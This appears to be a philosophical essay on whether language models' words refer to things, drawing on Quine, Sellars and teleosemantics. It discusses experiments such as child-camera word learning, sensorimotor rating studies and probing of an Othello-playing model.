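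To make membership plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages he composes by thought. He eventually writes "Get me out of here!" and, like Luke, makes a false claim about Peano. Most people would say he is referring to Peano. But Izzy is human and wants to get out, so the example may persuade us because of what he shares with us besides text.

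This account has more trouble with names that several people share. Suppose the training text mentions two women called Anna Weber, a chemist in Graz and a cellist in Leipzig, and a model writes that Anna Weber plays the cello and has discovered a new polymer. If a journalist wrote this, we could usually find out which woman she meant and which claim she got wrong. The model's sentence derives from texts about both women, and the history of the name doesn't determine which one it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the variety of the training text may make a model's reference indeterminate, and add that the same thing happens to people on a smaller scale. The journalist could also have confused the two women in her memory, but she usually has a purpose, such as reviewing a concert, that makes it clear whom she means.

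Externalists often require an intention as well. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when he calls the animal. To pass a name on, a speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a stronger requirement, that the speaker intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs about the person. Luke, who believes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, intends to refer to whoever proved it. That was Gödel, yet Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen find the weaker requirement more plausible, provided that the intention can be implicit, since a small child meets it without having thought about reference or communities. They leave open whether a language model can meet this requirement.

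In Kripke's example, the speaker's intention distinguishes continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one. Training can do something similar without any intention. It makes a model more likely to produce "Peano" where writers did, so the model's use agrees with theirs because it derives from theirs. Sellars would call this pattern-governed behaviour. If the intention matters only because it keeps the use of a name continuous, training may be an adequate substitute. The objection that referring is something a speaker does on purpose is a good reason to deny that the model refers to Peano, but the word "Peano" in its output may still refer to him.

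In their 2024 "internalist rejoinder" to Mandelkern and Linzen, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept the externalist conclusion for names like "Peano" but argue that it covers only a narrow class of expressions. Internalists think that for most words, what people can talk about depends on concepts in their minds. In the sentence "That book weighs a kilo and has been translated into thirty languages," the thing that weighs a kilo is a physical copy, which is not the thing that was translated. A chain of uses leading back to some early book would not explain how "book" can apply to both at once.

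Externalists can extend their account from names to words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "beech". It is hard to see how they could extend it to "because", and "book" is a doubtful case. The rejoinder therefore limits the externalist argument without refuting it. What a model's "book" means may depend on whether the model has anything like the concept of a book, and we cannot learn that from the history of the word.

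### Borrowed meaning and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish more strictly between words referring and the model referring. They begin by defending a view they associate with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are a cultural technology like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word refers to the poet in what Lederman and Mahowald call the basic way. The same word in a printed copy refers derivatively, because of its causal connection to what she wrote. If a page blows out of the book into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

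A photocopier has no access to anything that settles what "Shakespeare" refers to, so if Lederman and Mahowald are right about the copy, the third premise is false. But language models, unlike photocopiers, often produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address this with two simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from human texts and prints copies of them. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. Very rarely, it will print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but that string as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance.

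The second program takes a whole sentence and replaces any name in it with another. From the sentence about Shakespeare it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false and perhaps new, but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's grammar. Lederman and Mahowald suggest a rough test for this kind of dependence, which is whether the output would reliably have a certain feature if the input had it, and lack it if the input lacked it. Mandelkern and Linzen, who summarise the paper, say that the important feature for language models is the intelligibility of the text.

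So new sentences can have borrowed meaning. New names are harder to explain, and Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. Suppose a text-only model writes a poem and adds, "Let's call the fourth line Maud. Maud is a syllable too long." The line is new, so nobody had ever called it "Maud", and the name can't have borrowed its reference from the training text as "Shakespeare" did.

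Someone who regards models as libraries could reply that "Maud" is short for "the fourth line", and that the words in this description have borrowed meanings. I find this reasonable for "Maud", because the sentence that introduces the name is still in the text the model is continuing. It would be less convincing if the model used a new name consistently without introducing it. Lederman and Mahowald think that answering the problem makes the library view too complicated to be appealing. A simpler explanation would be that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, and meant to name the line. According to interpretationism, a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should therefore treat new names as some evidence that models have these states. Someone who rejects interpretationism can agree that the explanation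 is convenient but deny that it is true.

### What training selects for

A model's sentences may have borrowed meaning, as a photocopy does. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the stronger claim that a model's internal states can be about things independently of any interpreter. They call the question of whether this is possible the vector grounding problem, because the states are vectors, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes from its input. They do not claim that the model understands anything.

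*The Vector Grounding Problem* separates referential grounding from four other things that people call grounding: links between words and sensory representations, links between words and other words, common ground between people in conversation, and links to a store of facts. According to the paper, only referential grounding explains how a representation comes to be about something outside the system. The final version (2026) takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. The system's internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and a history of selection must have given the state that function.

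Text-only models can meet the first condition indirectly. People perceive things and write about them, so patterns in their texts carry information about those things. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others say and write, yet they can think about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because success at predicting text depends only on what someone wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for training in which success also depends on facts about the world. Suppose a model is asked which river flows through Vienna, and judges prefer "the Danube" to "the Rhine" because it is accurate. An internal state that carries information about Vienna's river helps the model produce the preferred answer. If training strengthens or preserves the state for that reason, carrying that information becomes the state's function. The model can then misrepresent the river, as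 the frog can misrepresent lead shot.

In the fuller 2025 text of the paper and a post about the published version, Coelho Mollo and Millière assess several kinds of training:

| Training | What counts as success | Does it suffice for referential grounding? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that rewards accuracy | Saying what is true | Yes, and this is the clearest case |
| Feedback that rewards helpful or harmless answers | Good effects on people | Arguably |
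| Examples of instructions and good responses | Matching the example response | Possibly, where following the instruction requires keeping track of the world |
| Predicting text | Matching the next token | Tentatively, in limited domains such as records of a board game |
| Matching photographs with their captions | Picking the right pairs | Doubtful |

Predicting text might suffice for a board game, because tracking the pieces is a more efficient way to predict legal moves than memorising records of games. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about ordinary text, because rules constrain it much less.

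On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether a model's states are about anything depends on the model's history. Suppose someone set a new model's parameters at random and they happened to match a trained model's exactly. Both models would give the same answers about Vienna, but only the trained model's states would be about Vienna. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raises a similar objection about real models. He argues that feedback is a relatively marginal stage of training that does not explain why the models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states were about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since simple animals have states that are about things and a very capable system might have none.

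That answer is consistent, but it limits what the model's states can be about, because feedback can give functions only to states that it tested. If the judges never asked about a certain village, training for accuracy may not have given the model any state that is about that village, even if the model describes it correctly.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* starts from the same kind of theory but concludes that the states of a model trained only on prediction represent how often expressions occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs. If most of the judges believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will reward the model for agreeing, and training will preserve the states that carry information about what the judges believe. The same difficulty arises for the girl, whose parents might have praised her for calling some foxes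 dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that judges who aim at accuracy are usually right, and that the truth explains why they agree with one another. This is a good reply where the judges can check the facts, but in other cases the theory doesn't seem to settle whether the states represent the river or what people believe about it.

### Circumventing the problem, and referential profiles

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. They compare two ways of answering a question. Let *h* be the situation of someone who wants to know something, including what she already knows. She can consult what people have written and interpret it. Let *P*ₕᵤₘₐₙ(*h*) be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could reach in this way. Or she can put the question to a model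 and interpret its output, which gives another set of claims, *P*ₐᵢ(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

*P*ₐᵢ(*h*) ⊆ *P*ₕᵤₘₐₙ(*h*),

that is, if every claim in the second set is also in the first. Floridi and colleagues call any other claim a hallucination. By this definition a hallucination can be true by luck, and a false claim is not a hallucination if the best human sources support it. When people in different situations would type the same question, a safe answer contains only claims that belong to all of their human sets. Someone in France and someone in Texas might both ask when the post office in Paris opens, and there may be no useful claim that is right for both.

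In this framework, people also have a direct link to the world through experience, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues infer that models exploit content people have already grounded. Their account keeps the third premise and explains why models are still useful.

Everyone in this debate agrees that a text-only model lacks unmediated access to the world. They disagree about whether it needs such access to refer, given that most people's access to uranium is also indirect. Floridi and colleagues could answer that human testimony begins with someone's experience, but so does the text that trains a model. In their framework, the user assigns meaning to the model's output in a separate step. That works for comparing the claims users end up with, but it can't by itself show that the words meant nothing before the user read them. A photocopied "Shakespeare" also circumvents the symbol grounding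 problem, yet it still refers if Lederman and Mahowald are right.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that both sides oversimplify reference by picturing it as a line from one word to one thing. Rhee replaces this picture with what he calls a referential profile, a structured set of dispositions to distinguish, infer, correct and continue, which can direct an expression towards something. Someone with a profile for "Paris" connects it with the Louvre and the Seine, doesn't confuse it with Paris, Texas, and will correct a person who says it is the capital of Germany. Different parts of the profile become active in a geography lesson and in a conversation about holidays.

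Rhee mainly disputes the first premise, or at least the way sceptics use it. The way people deal with Paris has affected which words appear near "Paris" in the training text, so the text is more than a set of empty shapes. Training converts these regularities into numerical relations inside the model. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human language and differs from a person's.

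Rhee's proposal helps to explain how a model uses one name appropriately in different contexts, which a causal chain alone doesn't explain. It is less convincing as an account of what reference is. Astronomers had a rich profile for "Vulcan", but the name referred to nothing, and Luke refers to Peano with almost no profile of him. Rhee rightly says that we judge whether other people are referring to something by how they use words in public, but how we detect reference may differ from what makes a word refer. He also accepts that chains of use can connect a word with its referent, so his account is best read as an addition to the externalist one.

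Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill go further. Lederman and Mahowald report that they take relations among concepts to constitute meaning, so a model can use words meaningfully without perceptual contact with what the words refer to. They therefore reject the second premise as a claim about meaning, but their argument doesn't refute it as a claim about reference, because Quine's shift changes what words refer to while preserving all the relations among them.

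### Quine and Sellars on a text-only model

When someone tries Quine's test for stimulus meaning on a text-only model, the test collects written reports instead of the patterns of light it would collect for a person. If she types "The field is empty. Rabbit?", the model answers no. If she types "A rabbit has just run into the field. Rabbit?", the report prompts it to answer yes. Since the model never witnesses an occasion together with other speakers, "There's a rabbit" can't be an observation sentence for it.

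A text-only model has no observation sentences of its own, except sentences about text. When shown the same paragraph, the model and a human reader can agree at once that it is in French or that it mentions a rabbit. Maud is a special case for the same reason, since the line it names is part of the model's own input.

A language model trained only on text has the apparatus of reference, at least outwardly. It uses "same", "another", "every" and relative clauses much as adult writers do. In Quine's account, a child builds this apparatus on observation sentences, which the model lacks. But Quine claimed to describe only one possible route to reference, so he couldn't object merely because the model took another. For him, a claim about what another speaker's words refer to is a proposal about how to translate them, and the best translation of the model's "rabbit" is plainly our "rabbit". I think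 he would have little reason to deny that the model's words refer, if its "yes" counts as assent.

Quine would say the defect is that a text-only model can't test its theories by observation. Observation sentences are also how people test their theories, but only more text could make the model stop assenting to "There are rabbits in Austria". It can report the evidence about rabbits that other people have gathered, but it can't gather any itself.

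In Sellars's terms, the model makes an enormous number of moves within the language but has no entry from rabbits and no exit to them. The job of "and" is almost entirely to connect sentences with other sentences, so the model's "and"s could still be •and•s. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a similar exception for logical words. But part of the job of "red" is to serve as a response to red things, and the model doesn't use it that way. A blind woman doesn't either, and we still class her "red" with ours. However, she makes many other entry moves, such as saying "hot" when she touches a stove, and the text-only model makes none.

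Sellars let such classifications depend on our purposes. We can class the model's "red"s as •red•s if we want to know what a sentence about traffic lights tells a driver, but we shouldn't if we want to know what the model can recognise. So on his account, whether the model's words refer can be a matter of degree.

He would be firmer that the model itself doesn't refer. In his later work, a system that refers has to perceive, want and act, and it has to map its surroundings and use the map to get around. Even if some structure inside a text-only model corresponded to the streets of Vienna, the model would never use it to get around. The history of the word "Vienna" connects the word to the city, but it doesn't give the model any use for a map.

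### Adding images, tools and feedback

Images change Quine's verdict a good deal. A model that receives a photograph of a field can agree with a person looking at the same photograph that there is a rabbit in it. Quine defined stimulus meaning by patterns of light rather than by rabbits, so a good photograph serves almost as well as the field. For Sellars, the image allows an entry move. A model that says "That's red" of a picture, and can also infer that the thing is coloured and not green all over, combines the parrot's ability to respond to red things with the text-only model's ability to draw inferences. It still has no exit move if it only describes pictures.

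Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. In their view, a model's states represent more than patterns of pixels only if it has the right training history. This recalls Searle's reply about the camera, though Searle thought that no program would be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with Quine because they ask what training selected a state to do, whereas he asks what a speaker would now assent to. By Quine's test, the trained model and its accidental duplicate would have the same observation sentences as soon as both were given cameras.

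Tools can connect a language model to current conditions without images. Suppose someone connects a model to the thermometer on the kitchen wall. The reading arrives as text, but nobody wrote it. It rises as the kitchen gets warmer, and the model's answer to "Is it over 20 degrees?" changes when the reading passes 20. The model and a person looking at the display can agree at once that it reads 21. In Quine's terms, the model can now test a prediction instead of repeating someone else's result.

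In Sellars's terms, tools also give a model exit moves. Suppose a model repairing a program has found a settings file in each of three folders, infers that there is one in the fourth, and issues a command to edit it. The command fails because no such file exists, and the model revises its account of the folders. Sellars's robot did much the same when it added a fourth wall to its tape and then found the back of the shed open. A model that keeps track of the folders, including the one it is working in, comes close to having a map on which it locates itself, although the map is of a computer's storage. Whether the model wants anything is as doubtful as it was for the robot vacuum cleaner.

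It also becomes less clear what refers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, to another component or to the whole running system. In the kitchen, the thermometer distinguishes warm air from cold and the model distinguishes one number from another, so it takes both to respond to the temperature in words.

Feedback from judges only partly resembles a parent's approval. Quine's teacher approves of "red" while she and the child are both looking at something red. A judge who prefers one answer about the Danube to another probably isn't looking at the river, and the model isn't either. By Quine's standards, such training makes the model's sentences agree with the judge's without giving the two a shared occasion for using them. This would trouble Sellars less, because judges who know what a good answer ought to be can shape a model's responses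 by that rule, as parents do with children, even if the model doesn't know the rule. But they shape only moves within the language unless the training also includes perception or action.

When developers train a model on tasks with checkable results, success no longer depends on a judge's beliefs but on results such as whether a program passes its tests. For Quine, this is closer to comparing a prediction with an observation. For Sellars, if the model uses tools during the task, the training can shape entry moves, inferences and exit moves together. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the training should be a good source of functions that concern more than text, though they mainly concern programs and files. Learning to keep track of files in this way does not connect a model's word "rabbit" with rabbits.

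Robots can extend the same kind of training to ordinary objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish robots in which a language model only passes commands to a separate controller from newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the state of the robot's body and its movements together. In the newer systems, training preserves some internal states because they help the robot achieve a particular result. Suppose such a robot has to fetch a red cup but, under a red lamp, brings a white one. It has failed whatever anyone says about the cup, and further training can change the internal state that caused the error.

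## Experiments on what learning systems discriminate and represent

Quine would first ask which scenes prompt which sentences from a learner, and Sellars would first ask whether the learner maps its surroundings and locates itself on the map. Experimenters can investigate both questions. In recent years they have trained programs on what a small child sees and hears, compared what people and text-trained models associate with words, and searched the internal states of other models for something that works like a map.

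### Words learned from a child's camera

The closest machine counterpart to a child learning observation sentences is a program trained on video from a camera on a child's head. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used about 500 hours of such video from three children, known as S, A and Y, recorded between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Each program learned from only one child's recordings. Speech-recognition software transcribed the speech, and the researchers paired each utterance with frames from about the next four seconds of video.

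One part of the program turns a frame into a vector, and another part turns an utterance into a vector of the same length. Training works on many pairs at a time. If **v**ᵢ is the vector for frame *i* and **u**ⱼ is the vector for utterance *j*, the program gives the right utterance for frame *i* the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ⱼ/τ),

where τ is a constant. Training lowers the average of −log *p*ᵢ, as it does in a language model, and then does the same from utterances to frames. Vectors from the same moment come to point in similar directions, and the others move apart. Nobody tells the program which word in "You want to pour that in the bucket?" goes with which part of the picture.

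The design comes from Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, who used 61 hours of video from child S, about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours over the period. They tested the program with 22 words, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs". In each trial it received a word and four frames, and it chose the frame whose vector was most similar to the word's. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They also tested four other programs for comparison:

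| Program | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on frames and the utterances that went with them | 61.6% |
| The same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% |
| The same, with the image part left in a random state | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% |
| The same image part, trained on frames that people had labelled | 81.6% |

Shuffling kept every word and every scene but destroyed the connection between them, and the program then did little better than guessing. So it had learned the words from what was in view when people used them. It also relied on what Quine called standards of similarity. Before the program was trained on any words, its image part had learned from the child's video which frames resemble which, and with a random image part instead, the program learned few words. Quine thought that children are born with such standards,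 but his account works equally well if they acquire some of them by looking. From the labelled frames, Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled example, the kind a teacher provides, is worth at least seven ordinary utterances.

The original test used frames from the same videos as the training frames, so a program could have done well by memorising those videos. Vong and Lake therefore trained a program on entirely different videos from child S. It scored 57.1 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent for a program trained on the original videos with the same kind of automatic transcript. This suggests that the program had not just memorised particular videos, though both sets showed the same home and many of the same toys. On a harder test with 41 words, the best programs for S, Y and A scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suggested that A's program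 did worst because A's parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show. If they are right, this supports Quine's view that a beginner needs speakers to talk about the scene they share with her.

By Quine's criteria, the programs have learned something like a child's first one-word sentences. A scene prompts a word, and the result fairly often agrees with the judgment of people looking at the same frame. But the test makes a program choose among four frames, whereas Quine's definition of stimulus meaning requires a yes or no to a single scene. A program can choose the best of the four even if yes would be the wrong answer for each of them.

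It is also unclear how much of a scene the program associates with each word. It turns the whole frame into one vector, so it might match "ball" with a ball or with the lawn where the family plays. Vong and colleagues tested it on 64 words using pictures of single objects against a white background, and its score fell to 34.7 per cent. CLIP scored 99.4 per cent on the same pictures, so they weren't ambiguous. The score may have fallen partly because the surroundings were missing and partly because the objects looked unlike the ones in the child's home. The researchers also mapped which regions of a frame contributed most to a match. For "ball" and "car" these were mostly the ball and the car, but for "cat" and "paper" they were sometimes elsewhere in the frame.

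The program mistakenly learned to associate the word "hand" with sand, because people in the recordings mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand. A parent would correct a child who made this mistake, but the program says nothing during training, so nobody can correct it. Mismatched pairs don't help either when people say both "hand" and "sand" in front of the same sand.

Later studies change what the program can pick out. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) say that a learner has to work out from such videos both when the thing someone named is in view and where in the picture it is. Their program, BabyMind, first divides each frame into candidate objects. It then follows each candidate through a short stretch of video around the utterance and keeps a running record of it, called an object file. It matches the utterance with the whole collection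 of files, since any of them might describe the thing named. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) also replaces still frames with video, which could matter for words like "throw".

BabyMind is built to follow one body through changes in how it looks, an ability that Quine left unexplained in his learner. The earlier programs learned "ball" without following anything, so a learner doesn't need this ability to attach a word to a kind of scene. It would need to follow bodies to tell this ball from another just like it, but the earlier programs weren't tested on that.

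None of these programs comes close to meeting Sellars's mapping condition. The child controlled where the program's camera pointed. The program has no record of its own location, and nothing it does depends on where the ball is. Like a parrot, it makes language-entry moves but no inferences or exit moves, though it has a larger vocabulary and learned without a trainer who rewards the right responses. The nearest it comes to inference is a modest correlation of 0.37 between how similar its words are to one another and how similar the corresponding pictures are. For example, "car" is closer to "road" than to "ball" in both.

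### What text preserves of touch, taste and movement

A text-only model has no images to learn from, but people write about what they see and feel, so their text should preserve some of the structure of their experience. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue, and people's use of the three words may reflect this. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites 2021 work by Abdou and colleagues in which models recovered parts of the perceptual structure of colour from text alone.

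Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four language models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Large groups of people had already rated the words, and the models received the same instructions. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measured how far people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measured how far they experience it by moving the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. All four models are now several generations old.

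On most of the seven general scales, the models ranked the words much as people did. GPT-3.5's ranking by pleasantness had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was weaker for the senses and generally weakest for movement. Xu and colleagues also asked whether a model was at least as similar to an individual person as one person is to another. They compared each of the four models with people on every scale:

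| Scales | Comparisons | No evidence that the model was less similar |
|---|---|---|
| General | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six of the successes on the senses and movement belonged to GPT-4. Neither text-only model had any.

Images may have closed part of the gap. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales that are closely related to vision in people's ratings, such as how easily one can picture a thing. This relation to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between scales, but only 26 per cent when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini with PaLM. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome Xu and colleagues' study because it helps separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts.

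However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its use of images, and its developer has published few details of how it was trained. GPT-4 also improved on taste, which images can't convey directly. A standard measure of how far the model fell short of human similarity on taste dropped from 2.79 for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4. Gemini, which was also trained on images, scored 5.03, barely better than PaLM's 5.46. Learning from images may have helped GPT-4 indirectly, as Xu and colleagues suggest for touch, but the model may simply have learned more from text.

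Newer models still show some gaps of this kind. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two experiments from cognitive science on 21 models. People who list the properties of an abstract concept such as justice often mention feelings, other people and things they can see or do. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's in this respect. But the researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to these aspects of a concept. A model may therefore contain some of the relevant information without using it much when it lists properties.

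A model's ratings may understate what it has learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a finding by Wu, Conde and colleagues that training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. This training may teach a model how to apply what it had already learned from people's writing about smells, since a limited number of ratings can't supply a sense of smell.

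*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a text-only model's representations didn't differ measurably from those of a system with senses, there would be little basis for claiming that the senses matter to the question being asked. If they do differ, the two can't be equally good models of the human mind. Either result concerns how closely the models resemble people and doesn't settle what a word refers to. For example, a person born without a sense of smell might rate "flower" badly and still be talking about flowers.

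By Quine's criteria, the ratings don't measure whether a model can discriminate scenes, because the model receives the word "flower" and returns a number without having to distinguish a flower from anything else. The instructions also asked how "human beings" would rate each word. For Sellars, giving a rating is a move within the language, so even a perfect score would not give a text-only model the entry moves it lacks. The low scores for movement do show that these models had not learned some things about bodies that can be put into words.

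### Matching pictures and words without pairs

If text preserves enough structure, someone should be able to match words with pictures without ever seeing the two together. For example, she might have ten piles of photographs, each of one kind of thing, such as cats, dogs or aeroplanes, and ten words in a language she doesn't know. She knows how similar the piles look to one another and how similarly speakers use the words. If speakers use two of the words alike, and differently from most of the rest, those words might go with the cats and the dogs.

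Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, had a computer do this with vectors from more than 30 image models and 27 language models. Let *X*(*i*, *j*) be the similarity between piles *i* and *j*, and let *Y* be the corresponding table for words. The computer looks for the pairing π that makes the two tables agree best, for example by minimising

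Σᵢⱼ (*X*(*i*, *j*) − *Y*(π(*i*), π(*j*)))².

Ten piles and ten words allow 3,628,800 pairings, so a computer can check them all. A random pairing gets 10 per cent of the words right on average, and most of the models did better. DINOv2, an image model trained without captions or labels, did best, with up to 80 per cent on one set of ten classes and 100 per cent on a version with sharper pictures.

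To test larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues searched two collections of 100 classes for subsets in which pictures and words had similar structures. Pictures and words could be matched accurately in many of the subsets with fewer than 40 classes, but accuracy fell as the subsets grew. The researchers used the correct pairing to choose the subsets, so the results show that well-matched subsets exist, but not that someone who didn't know the pairing could have found them. The best image model on the larger sets was usually CLIP, whose training on captioned images had already connected pictures with words.

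Even in the small experiments, people had chosen the ten classes, sorted the photographs into them, and made sure that each class had exactly one word before the matching began. Schnaus and colleagues replaced the human sorting with a program that sorted unlabelled photographs into ten groups by similarity. The best combination of models then labelled 51.1 per cent of the photographs correctly. This is well above chance, but people still supplied the number of classes and the ten words.

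Symmetry is a deeper limit. If every other class were as similar to cats as to dogs, swapping the two words would leave the sum above unchanged, and more computing could not reveal the right pairing. In some cases, real classes are irregular enough to avoid this problem. The method escapes Quine's permutation argument only because it holds the two measures of similarity fixed.

The experiment shows that how people use words carries information about how things look. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of grounding, this helps to show that a model's states carry information about things, but not that training gave those states the function of carrying it. A separate program found the pairing after both models had finished training, and neither model used it. The language model couldn't recognise a cat any better than before. Quine might compare the experimenter to a translator who has found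 a good dictionary, which teaches neither speaker anything.

### A board inside a game-playing model

A language model might contain something more like a map than a table of similarities. The experiment that made this idea popular used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. When a player encloses a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips the enclosed discs to her colour.

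*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a small language model trained only on records of Othello games, each a list of the squares where players placed their discs. Four of the board's 64 squares are filled at the start, which leaves 60 possible moves, and the model received each move as an arbitrary token. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. In the version that later researchers studied most, a computer generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so the model learned which moves were legal but not which were good. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

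To find out whether the model keeps track of the discs, researchers train a much simpler program called a probe. The probe takes the vector **h** that the model computes at some point in a game and predicts what is on a given square. A linear probe uses a weighted sum. It might output "black" if **w**·**h** + *b* is greater than zero and "white" otherwise. Researchers adjust **w** and *b* to make these predictions as accurate as possible. If the probe succeeds on new games, researchers can decode the colour of the disc on that square from the model's states.

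Decoding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Someone can work out when it rained from a shop's record of daily umbrella sales, but the till doesn't use information about the weather. The risk of wrongly inferring use is greater in Othello because the list of moves determines the board. A sufficiently powerful probe could itself compute the board from any state that preserved the list. This is one reason to prefer simple probes and to compare the trained model with an untrained one.

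Even a simple probe can't always show which of several features the model uses. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same model and found that probes gave different results depending on whether they described discs as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. The two descriptions contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is, so the difference in results concerned how the model's states encode the board. It didn't establish what the model does with that encoding.

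An intervention tests use directly. Suppose the probe reads a square as black. The experimenter replaces **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − 2((**w**·**h** + *b*)/|**w**|²)**w**,

which reverses the sign of the probe's sum and changes as little else as possible. The probe now reads the square as white. The experimenter then lets the model continue from **h**′ and looks at which moves it predicts. If it predicts the moves that would be legal with a white disc on that square, the feature was helping to produce its predictions. If nothing changes, the probe had found something like the rain in the shop's records. *Emergent World Representations* reported interventions of this general kind, though with a different method of changing the states, and the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board.

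A successful intervention is much better evidence than decoding, but it has limits. The model might never produce the altered vector on its own, so the vector's effect may not show how the model normally works. The experimenter also needs a control, such as an equally large change in another direction, because any large enough change will alter the output. The result also applies only to the output she measured, since a state can help to predict legal moves without being available for anything else.

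*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) more exactly describes the world model researchers hoped to find as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves structure (a homomorphism). In Othello, this would mean that updating the model's state for a board with a move gives its state for the resulting board. This is close to Sellars's picturing, but it omits the other part of his mapping condition, because the model has no position on the board and nothing there to steer around.

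### Predicting well without the mechanics

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how foundation models use their knowledge when learning something new. They reasoned that someone who understands how a system works will generalise from a few examples in ways that fit that understanding. For instance, if two lists of Othello moves lead to the same board, anyone who thinks in terms of boards will treat the lists alike in any new task about the board.

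The researchers therefore invented many small tasks. In each one they assigned 0 or 1 at random to every possible board, trained the model further on a few examples, and looked at its answers for other games. They measured two things:

- whether the model gave the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board;
- whether it tended to give different answers for lists that lead to different boards.

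Both measures matter, because a model that always answers 1 does perfectly on the first and fails the second. Vafa and colleagues compared models that had first learned to predict games with models of the same design that had learned nothing. They also used a simpler world, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of up to five positions. A perfect score is 1:

| Model and world | Same state, same answer: untrained | Trained | Different states, different answers: untrained | Trained |
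|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Othello | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer, five positions | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| LSTM, five positions | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |

Training a transformer, the design behind most current language models, to predict moves in Othello games did not make it more likely to treat identical boards alike, and made it more likely to treat different boards alike. Yet its top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time.

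The models seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong, but the board it drew still had the right legal moves. Two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction, so training doesn't reward the model for telling them apart at that point. The difference may matter a few moves later, but a transformer can use the whole list of moves for each prediction.

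This result is compatible with the interventions on the Othello model. The model's states may encode much of the board, and the model may use that information to predict moves but draw on only part of it for a new task. But the result complicates Coelho Mollo and Millière's tentative suggestion that predicting records of a board game might give a model's states the function of representing the pieces. Training may instead have given them the function of representing which moves are allowed. The same difficulty arose over whether the frog represents flies or small dark moving things.

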